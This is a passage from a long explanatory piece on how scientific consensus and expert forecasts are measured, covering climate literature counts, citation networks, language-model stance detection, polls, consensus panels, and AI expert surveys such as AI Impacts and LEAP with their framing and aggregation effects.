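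Andrew Skuce and other members of Cook's team answered in *Does It Matter if the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming is 97%* (2016) that a paper can disagree without its abstract containing a rejection. Their evidence came from researchers whom Cook's team had asked to rate their own papers in full. The volunteers had marked 12 of these 2,142 papers as rejections, while the researchers marked 39. These ratings also gave Powell some support, because researchers rated more than half of the supposedly neutral papers as endorsements. Only 14% of the people Cook's team emailed replied, so neither result is very secure.

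Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, found 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and rated a random 3,000. After they removed off-topic papers, 2,718 remained, of which four were sceptical. Agreement was 99.85% if papers that took no position counted as agreeing, and 99.53% if those papers were left out. They preferred the first figure because they thought a researcher who doubted the human cause would be unlikely to publish many studies of the impacts without ever mentioning the doubt. They also searched the full set for words common in sceptical papers, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and found 28 sceptical papers among the 1,000 that the search ranked most likely to be sceptical.

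In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014), the economist Richard Tol criticized the count on other grounds. He pointed out that most of the papers were about impacts or policy, and that an expert on carbon taxes has no special knowledge of what heats the atmosphere. Among papers that took a position, 99.4% of those on impacts and policy attributed the warming to humans, compared with 92.8% of those on methods and ancient climates. Counting only explicit statements, the rates were 98.6% and 94.4%. Tol also estimated that the volunteers had mislabelled 6.7% of abstracts, and that correcting these would lower the consensus to 91%.

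Tol's figure of 91% does not hold up. *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) showed that Tol's correction creates about 300 rejections that no volunteer had recorded. The correction assumes that neutral papers are as likely as any others to move along the scale, but only 1.8% of disputes over neutral papers ended in a rejection. The reply does not address who is qualified, which seems to me the stronger part of the criticism.

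 Tol, for his part, wrote that he had very little reason to doubt the consensus itself.

With a consensus this lopsided, it makes little difference whether one leaves out the papers that take no position, which gives 97.1%, or counts them as agreement, which gives 99.3%. For a contested technology, that choice could decide the answer. Suppose that, out of 1,000 papers on a new reactor design, 60 conclude that it will work, 40 conclude that it won't, and 900 study some component without taking a position. The consensus is 60% by Cook's method and 96% by Powell's. A literature count also gives more weight to experts who publish more. A professor with forty papers counts forty times, while an engineer at a company that publishes nothing doesn't count at all, even though the engineer may know the most about whether the reactor works.

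### Citation networks

The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman wanted to measure consensus without having anyone judge the papers. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), they represented a field as a network, with papers as points and citations as links. In a divided field, papers mostly cite others from their own camp, so the network falls into clusters with few links between them. As consensus forms, those divisions matter less to the network's overall shape.

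The standard measure of how far a network divides is modularity. For each camp, it takes the share of all links that fall inside the camp and subtracts the share that would fall there if papers were linked at random:

modularity = sum over camps of [ links inside the camp / all links − (link ends in the camp / all link ends)² ]

Suppose ten papers are split into two camps of five, with 20 citations among them. If nine citations fall inside each camp and two run between the camps, each camp holds half of the link ends and contributes 9/20 − (1/2)² = 0.20, so the modularity is 0.40. If five citations fall inside each camp and ten run between them, each camp contributes 5/20 − (1/2)² = 0, which means papers cite their own camp no more often than chance would predict. In practice, a program tries many divisions and keeps the one with the highest modularity.

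Shwed and Bearman tested the idea on questions that scientists have since settled, including whether smoking and coffee cause cancer (only smoking does). They later described three routes a literature can take. Climate research followed a spiral, in which answers quickly raised new questions in new areas. Smoking research in the 1950s followed a cycle, returning to old questions. Research on autism and vaccines stayed flat while scientists answered irrelevant criticism from outside.

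Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that the method treats citations as friendly and missing citations as disagreement, when scientists also cite work to attack it. Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would require expert judgement, which they had set out to avoid.

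Missing citations are harder to interpret, because two groups may ignore each other when they work on different topics, and a growing field usually divides into specialities. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of HIV/AIDS research in two journals, found that modularity rose over the two decades to 2008, apart from a sharp fall in both journals after they began labelling articles by discipline in 1999. The new labels are unlikely to have made scientists agree more. Even where the measure works, it shows that a field has stopped splitting into camps but not what the field has concluded.

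### Language models as readers

A language model can read thousands of papers and, unlike a citation graph, identify what each one concludes. It does this more accurately when a paper's view is explicit. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), a model sorted citations into supporting, contrasting and merely mentioning, a distinction that Shwed and Bearman thought would need experts. Its agreement with the majority of three human readers had a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

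Language models are less reliable when experts' views are harder to judge. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) used three models to classify quotations from psychologists who use Bayesian models, which describe thinking as the updating of probabilities. The task was to judge whether each psychologist believed the brain really works this way or only found the mathematics useful. The models scored 0.76 for reliability against one expert on 50 test quotations. Across 6,858 quotations, their agreement with each other was 0.83 where the stance was fairly clear and 0.14 in the ambiguous middle. An earlier set of instructions had scored higher, 0.81, because the models had nearly always picked the midpoint of each category. The expert noticed this, but the score alone would have suggested an improvement. Most articles also contained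 quotations from four or more of the seven categories, so a single label per paper would have hidden much of the variation.

In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) applied a language model to about 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Physicists have argued for decades about why some superconductors work at unusually high temperatures. The model scored each paper's support for nine explanations, and the scores shifted as researchers discovered new materials. The overall pattern held when the team reworded the instructions and swapped in other models on 50 papers, but the team did not measure how often the scores matched an expert's reading of the same papers.

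Models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes, just as experts who share a source can, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. In *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026) had ten models score 31 neuroscience studies. The models agreed far more than expected by chance, but that doesn't establish whether their scores were correct. Using different models does help. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), five runs of one model matched human reviewers 89.2% of the time, while a vote among five different models matched them 93.3% of the time. That task was extracting data from papers, which is easier than judging a stance.

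A language model can count only the papers it can access. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested several tools against a published review of 102 articles on a weather pattern. It found that the tools could help a researcher find and read articles but did not synthesise them effectively. It advises users to check whether older articles or whole publishers are missing.

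### Asking one question

Polls avoid the problem of papers that take no position by asking people what they think. The results depend heavily on who is asked. In a 2009 poll by Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman, 80% of Earth scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming, compared with 97.4% of actively publishing climate scientists (75 of 77), according to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* (2021). The results also depend on the wording. The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth told Carbon Brief, for *Dispelling myths and silently shaping progress*, that very small changes can easily shift the perceived consensus.

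The philosopher Peter Vickers and a network of colleagues have tried to make such polls large and quick. A coordinator at each institution emails its scientists a single statement, and they choose one of five answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement, which takes about ten seconds. In June 2023 the network invited 20,085 scientists in 12 countries to judge whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. It received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 34%, which is high for an email survey. Because the question is short, the network can repeat it to track changes in opinion.

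Vickers and others used a similar survey in 2024 to ask about life beyond Earth. Of 521 astrobiologists, 86.6% agreed that at least basic life probably exists elsewhere in the universe, and fewer than 2% disagreed. Nobody had found such life, so the astrobiologists were reasoning from the number of planets and the chemistry of life, and the poll measured how many of them found that reasoning persuasive.

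The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled his field three times on whether P equals NP. Roughly, this is the question of whether a computer that can quickly check the answer to a problem can always find the answer quickly too. In 2002, 61% of 100 respondents thought that P and NP were different. The share rose to 83% of 152 respondents in 2012 and 88% of 124 in 2019, when it was 99% among those who had thought hardest about the problem. No proof appeared in those years. Part of the rise may be due to a change in who answered, since respondents volunteered, and 22% had offered no opinion in 2002. The later respondents shared a long record of failed attempts to find fast methods, which is evidence that P and NP differ, though mathematicians would not accept it as proof.

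### Panels and joint reports

Between 1977 and 2013 the US National Institutes of Health ran consensus conferences on disputed medical questions. Each panel was made up of people who had not taken a public side. They listened to specialists for about two days, drafted a statement overnight and presented it the next morning. In January 1997 one panel declined to recommend regular mammograms for all women in their forties. The Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution supporting the scans, and the published statement carried a dissent by two panel members. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, who studied the programme, concluded that most of its conferences met after specialists had already reached agreement. In those cases the statements were useful for telling other doctors what specialists thought, but did little to settle open questions.

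Governments and observer organisations nominate specialists as authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the panel's elected bureau selects from the nominees. The authors rate evidence and agreement separately, then combine the ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The foreword to the first report, in 1990, acknowledged "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate" (quoted by the climate scientist Judith Curry in her 2015 blog post *Scientists speaking with one voice*).

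Experts writing a joint statement can reach agreement by weakening its claims. If a draft by ten experts says that fusion electricity will cost more than solar power in 2050, four of them might object. Two might still object to "will probably cost more". All ten might accept that fusion "may face cost challenges", because that is compatible with any outcome. A reader who sees ten signatures can't tell that the experts disagreed about whether fusion would cost more than solar, which is what an electricity planner would need to know.

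An expert panel can also reach agreement by leaving out what its members can't settle. The climate panel's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, excluding any rapid change in how ice flows off Greenland and Antarctica. The panel disclosed this in a note, but many readers saw only the range. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* that year that the emphasis on consensus had obscured the less certain and more dangerous outcomes.

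John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) explains how experts who disagree can honestly sign a consensus statement. It distinguishes what the members of a group believe from what they are willing to let stand as the group's position. Its example is a group of geneticists who hid their differences over radiation in 1956. Their estimates of the harm from a given dose varied widely, but they recommended a single limit, an average of 10 roentgens of man-made radiation to the reproductive organs by the age of 30. Beatty and Alfred Moore later argued that a scientific body gains authority when people can question it, so a report that includes minority views can deserve more trust than a unanimous one.

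The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, describes some of the disagreements among its experts. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel. The first edition reported that some experts thought people losing control of AI systems was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but serious enough to need attention. Calling the experts "concerned" would have been accurate for many of them but much less informative.

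The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, records agreement on research priorities for AI safety, covering how to build trustworthy systems, assess their risks and control them in use. An organising committee drafted the text and revised it with comments from a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. A researcher who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2100 could both endorse these priorities, so readers can learn very little from the document about when its supporters expect AGI.

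### Signed statements

An open letter is easier to organise than a report. The organisers write the text, invite whom they like, and publish the names of those who sign. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed at first. Two months later BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity, which more than 1,300 people signed. Neither list shows how many people read the text and declined to sign, so the totals can't show which view is more common. The nonprofit's statement also gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

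Signatures show that named people are willing to be associated with a claim. That was news in 2023, when the heads of leading AI companies signed a warning about their own products. In another statement, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. The institute did not specify who would measure that consensus or how large a majority it would require.

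### From present facts to future technology

Literature counts and polls work best on questions that existing evidence can answer. Physicists agree that two forms of hydrogen release energy when they fuse, and that in December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it. A literature count would show overwhelming support for both statements. Together they rule out the claim that fusion power is impossible in principle, but they don't establish when it will be available, what it will cost or what share of the electricity market it will have.

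Silence also can't be taken as agreement here. A paper on sea-level rise may omit the cause of warming because its readers already accept it, but a paper on reactor magnets omits the price of fusion electricity in 2045 because its authors never studied it. Counting the magnet paper as support for any forecast about fusion would credit its authors with an opinion they didn't express.

Even a complete and honest poll can miss what a field's members know collectively. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to a reactor. Suppose it is equally likely that the reactor works, that its magnets fail, or that its wall fails. One engineer has private tests showing that the magnets hold, and another has tests showing that the wall holds. Each of them puts the chance of success at 50%, and everyone else says 33%. Together, the two engineers'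 tests show that the reactor works. If the pollster shows everyone the answers and asks again, the two will become certain only if they realise that their evidence is different. If they assume that they ran the same test, they will stay at 50%. If they are unsure how far their evidence overlaps, they will end at about 69%. Someone who saw only the final percentage could not tell these cases apart, but the engineers could have settled the matter by discussing their tests.

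Pooling the evidence may not be enough to get experts to agree on when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They also note that the field lacks forecasts that have already come due, which could show whose conclusions deserve more weight. Climate scientists, by contrast, can check their shared account of warming against more than a century of temperature readings.

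## Expert surveys and what their wording does to the answers

Researchers usually use surveys to collect forecasts of what a field expects, as opposed to what it has already established. They list the people who count as experts (the sampling frame), invite some or all of them, and get replies from a fraction. They ask each person for dates or probabilities, then combine the answers into one figure (aggregation). Each of these choices can move the published date by years, and some can move it by decades.

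Answers depend on who is asked, even when the question stays the same. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the research, whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 39% of the adults expected it to, compared with 91% of the staff. The staff know the systems much better, but they also chose to work for a company that builds them.

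### Who answers

The main repeated survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's team at the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 results came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, about 21,800 people. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 responded, a rate of 15%.

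When a survey selects experts by publication record, outsiders can easily check who qualifies. But like a literature count, this method misses engineers at companies that publish little. It also includes many people who are fairly new to the field. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

A response rate of 15% leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose the organisers write to 100 researchers and 15 reply, nine of whom (60%) expect a certain machine to exist by 2040. Among all 100 researchers, the share could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the other 85 agree, to 94%, if all of them do. Even if researchers who expect the machine are only twice as likely to reply as those who don't, a field in which 43% expect it will produce 60% among the replies.

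After Grace summarised the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) online, a reader objected that many AI researchers are not very worried about AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers thought the results leaned towards alarm. It also reported that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has taken money from Open Philanthropy, a funder that promotes effective altruism, a movement known for its gloomy view of advanced AI.

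Grace and colleagues tried to prevent bias in who replied. Their invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so they offered the money to everyone. They also looked up public details for 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, and women 66% as common. Most of these traits had no clear link to people's forecasts, but respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to match people 11 years earlier than the others did. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, so a perfectly balanced sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

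The best evidence against a large bias on the question of risk comes from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. These respondents are unlikely to have replied because the subject worried them. The comparison doesn't show whether other researchers declined because they disliked the exercise. In 2024 Grace gave people a way to explain why they had declined, and only 12 did, two of whom said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

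### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues asked when machines could outdo people at every task and when they could do so in every occupation. Each question went to a random subset of respondents, and the results rest on 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. The combined forecasts reached 50% in these years:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
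| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In all three surveys, respondents gave a later date for when machines could do every occupation than for when they could do every task. The date for occupations should not be later, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The surveys assigned the questions at random, so differences between the respondents can't explain the gap.

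The remaining explanations for the gap concern the questions themselves. Some people may have answered the occupations question as if it were about adoption, as an earlier section described. Grace and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the occupations date may include the chance of a war or some other catastrophe. To account for the whole gap, respondents would have to put the chance of a disaster that permanently stops AI from getting there at nearly 40%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the forecast for tasks reaches about 80% by 2110, and it would take a chance that large to lower this to 50%.

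The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing or mathematics. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon may well find it harder to believe that machines will do "every occupation" than "every task", which brings no particular job to mind. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Grace and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other and say they don't know which is right.

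The survey also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it. At the same speed, the rest would take a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years they forecast for every task and far below the 93 they forecast for every occupation.

Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Someone who learns about the survey from one of the six will think that AI researchers expect human-level machines around 2047, and won't know that the same survey also produced 2116.

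### Years and probabilities

A framing effect is a change in people's answers that comes from the wording or format of a question when its meaning stays the same. Grace and colleagues built a test for one into all their questions about dates. They gave half of the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They gave the other half three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked for the probability that the event would happen within each. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023:

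| Event | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task. Those who had to name a year gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance, while those who had to name a probability gave that same 20-year period a median chance of only 30%. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, which put the 50% point 17 years away (2040) for the first group and 34 years away (2057) for the second. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, though the team doesn't know which is more accurate.

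The formats may push people in different directions. Asking for the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening more or less invites people to assume that it will happen, and a sceptic has to type "never" into a box meant for a number. (The team counted "never" as 100 million years.) A sceptic asked for the probability that it will happen in the next ten years can simply write 0%.

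### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

Small probabilities are even more sensitive to format. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% when the question covered any cause involving AI, and also 5% when it covered only the next 100 years. It was 10% when the question covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is just one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

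A much larger effect appeared in a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When people instead saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller.

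The people in that study were college graduates from the general public, not AI researchers or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues say that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, although mathematical training may partly protect them. The FAQ gives two reasons to doubt that the effect applies. First, a researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Second, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the others, whereas one would expect careful thought to lower the figures if the format were misleading people.

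Neither reason settles which format is better. A box for a percentage may nudge people towards numbers between 1 and 100, and a list of freak accidents may nudge them towards similarly low odds. The college graduates had probably never thought about the question before, so their answers depended mostly on the format. A median of 5% from that group is therefore weak evidence of what its members believed, and even weaker evidence of the actual risk.

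### From many answers to one number

Even when everyone answers the same question in the same format, the organisers still have to choose how to combine the answers. Suppose three experts give a new reactor a 2%, a 10% and a 60% chance of working by 2040. The mean is 24% and the median is 10%. Forecasting researchers often recommend the geometric mean of odds instead. It starts by turning each probability into odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

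2% → 2/98 = 0.020, 10% → 10/90 = 0.111, 60% → 60/40 = 1.5

Multiplying the odds together and taking the cube root, because there are three experts, gives 0.150. As a probability, that is 0.150 / 1.150, or 13%.

A regulator who acts on any risk above 20% would act on the mean and ignore the other two. The methods also differ in how they treat extreme answers, as a change to the most sceptical expert shows:

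| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 60% | 24% | 10% | 13% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 60% | 23% | 10% | 2.5% |

The sceptic is now 200 times as sure that the reactor will fail. The mean hardly changes and the median stays the same, but the geometric mean of odds falls by four-fifths. That fall is sensible if the sceptic has found a flaw in the design, and a mistake if they just typed a very small number to mean "no". A single answer of exactly 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero whatever the other two experts thought. Unlike some structured protocols, none of the three methods accounts for how well each expert has forecast before.

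Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski used the median. He had wanted to try the geometric mean of odds but couldn't, because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%. He also pooled the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight, since they ask for nearly the same thing.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
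|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the original method puts the 50% date for occupations at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The mean produces a long, flat curve. A few people who expect human-level AI very soon make it start earlier, and a few who expect it never to arrive make it end later, which is why one row of the table extends to 2843. For occupations, the answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average of about 40 or 50% would describe hardly anyone's answer.

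Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience and had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He was much more confident that reports should show how far experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. He also found that the curves Grace's team used could not pass exactly through three points. In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Better curves changed the combined result very little. If readers can remember only one sentence, he would prefer that it give two dates instead of one, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

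### Asking the same people again

Grace's team sends each survey to a new list of authors, so some of the change between surveys could come from a change in who replies. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in 2025 and plans to run it for three years, with a new set of questions roughly every month. The panel includes 339 experts, along with about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public for comparison.

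LEAP's organisers choose their experts and define "expert" more broadly than Grace's team does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered the second set of questions were 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. LEAP's median "expert" forecast is therefore mostly the opinion of people outside computer science. That is reasonable for questions about jobs or electricity use, but less obviously so for questions about what a model will be able to do.

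Panellists also explain their forecasts, and these explanations can show whether two people who both say 30% have the same reasons. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of them in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They also found that about half of the uncertainty in the forecasts came from each expert's own doubt and about half from disagreement between experts. For example, if one expert expects a machine in 2040 and another in 2060, and each thinks they could easily be out by 10 years, the doubt and the disagreement contribute equally.

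Experts can disagree widely. One question in 2025 was whether AI would, by 2040, solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous hard problems in mathematics. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, but Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave it about 81% or higher and another quarter gave it about 30% or lower.

In April and May 2026, the panel again answered one of its first questions, rating how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases reflect changes of mind by the same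 people, but the comparison omits anyone who left the panel in between.

### A question about other people's answers

One of LEAP's first questions caused a dispute in November 2025. The institute had described three futures for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

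Readers of the launch post objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 90%. In LEAP's case, the link between the two depends on how panellists expect one another to vote. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 10% will choose it even if it isn't. Writing *p* for the expert's own probability of rapid progress, an answer of 23% means

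0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.23, so *p* = 16%

Another expert might expect the panel to be slow to recognise rapid progress, with only half choosing it if it happens and nobody choosing it otherwise. For that expert, an answer of 23% means a 46% probability of rapid progress. Nobody can tell from the answer alone which of these assumptions a panellist made, and some panellists, including a superforecaster who admitted it, had misread the question.

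The institute asked about the panel's own vote because the vote will have a definite result. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so a direct question might never have an agreed answer, which would leave the organisers unable to score forecasts or reward accurate ones. The researchers also pointed out that this was one of 18 questions and that their main findings did not depend on it. They still accepted the criticism, and changed both the report and the launch post to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". One critic suggested also asking for the probability of rapid progress, which would have shown what the experts believed even though nobody could score it.

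The same readers criticised the choice of futures. Even in the slow one, AI handled about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less progress had no lower option, and might have taken "slow" as a hint about what was normal. One of the report's authors replied that panellists were choosing the "best match", so the slow future also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow future had already arrived.

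In 2026 the institute asked about AGI with a better version of the same idea. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. That is a single event that will either happen or not. The median expert gave it an 80% chance and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The institute's own summary gives 2050 as the median forecast, but the "if" matters. An 80% chance of its happening at all, times a 50% chance of its coming by 2050, is only 40%. On the experts' other answers, the chance reaches 50% at about 2057. (This is rough, because medians from a group don't multiply exactly.)

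Most of LEAP's questions avoid these difficulties because they concern something an outsider can measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a question from late 2025, in which panellists forecast the best score that any AI model would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the ninth set of questions, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. That is a far smaller disaster than the extinction that Grace's team asked about, which had a probability of 5%, so a headline that AI experts expect "catastrophe" could refer to either.

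### An opinion with no date

Some widely quoted surveys don't include a forecasting question. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a panel's report on the future of the field, which included a poll of 475 AI researchers. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

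A respondent could have ticked "very unlikely" when asked whether scaling current approaches would produce AGI and still expected AGI in 2028, because they thought somebody was about to find a new approach. Journalists nevertheless often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away. The question also gives no deadline. If scaling ever produces AGI, that will count against the researchers who ticked "unlikely", but they can never be shown to be right, because supporters of scaling can always say that it needs more time. Nor does the question define which approaches count as current. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032 in a system that is much larger than those of 2025 and was also trained in a new way. Supporters of scaling would credit the size and sceptics would credit the new training, so both could claim to have been right. The poll does record what 475 people thought of one research strategy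 in 2025, which may help somebody deciding which research to fund.

### What a survey adds to an impression

An official who learns what AI researchers expect from articles and conversations doesn't know how many people those views came from. The 2023 survey reports that 2,778 of about 18,000 published authors replied, so the official can consider whether the missing replies would change the results. The survey also shows how widely the answers vary, whereas someone who hears only that experts expect human-level AI in 2047 may think the field roughly agrees. Question wording affects informal impressions too, since a reporter can ask a scientist "when?" or "how likely by 2040?", but readers usually can't tell which question the reporter asked.

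Repeated surveys can also measure how forecasts change. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents expected machines to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six. Grace and colleagues had added four publication venues in 2023, so they checked respondents from the original two separately and found very similar opinions. The question format can't explain the change either, because even the 2023 respondents who answered in the slower format put the 50% point 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the two formats combined in 2022. Some forecasts moved in the other direction, and of the 18 narrower tasks that the team had asked about in 2016, respondents in 2023 expected 15 later than the 2016 respondents had. These changes don't show that the forecasts are right. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated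 it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts had predicted too little progress for the previous 18 months.

Comparisons over time work only if the organisers keep the questions the same. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted, but the newer figure includes people who want to stop, an option the 2023 respondents didn't have, and it concerns only the most advanced systems. Grace's team repeated its survey in 2024 with almost the same questions, which would allow a direct comparison with 2023, but had not published the results by mid-2026.

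## Structured expert judgement

A survey can reach thousands of people, but its organisers learn very little about each one. Grace's team could not ask respondents how they had interpreted "every occupation", and could not tell whether the people who wrote 5% were good at estimating small probabilities. Structured expert judgement uses a more careful procedure with fewer people, often between four and twenty. The organisers train them to express uncertainty in numbers, define each question precisely, and combine the answers by a documented method. In some versions they also test the experts.

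Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, count a procedure as structured if its questions have a clear operational meaning, its rules are open to review, its organisers take steps against known biases, they document everything, and the answers can be compared with data. These requirements are a response to the poor record of experts left to themselves, who are often overconfident and unreliable, as shown by research collected in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, a chapter on expert judgement.

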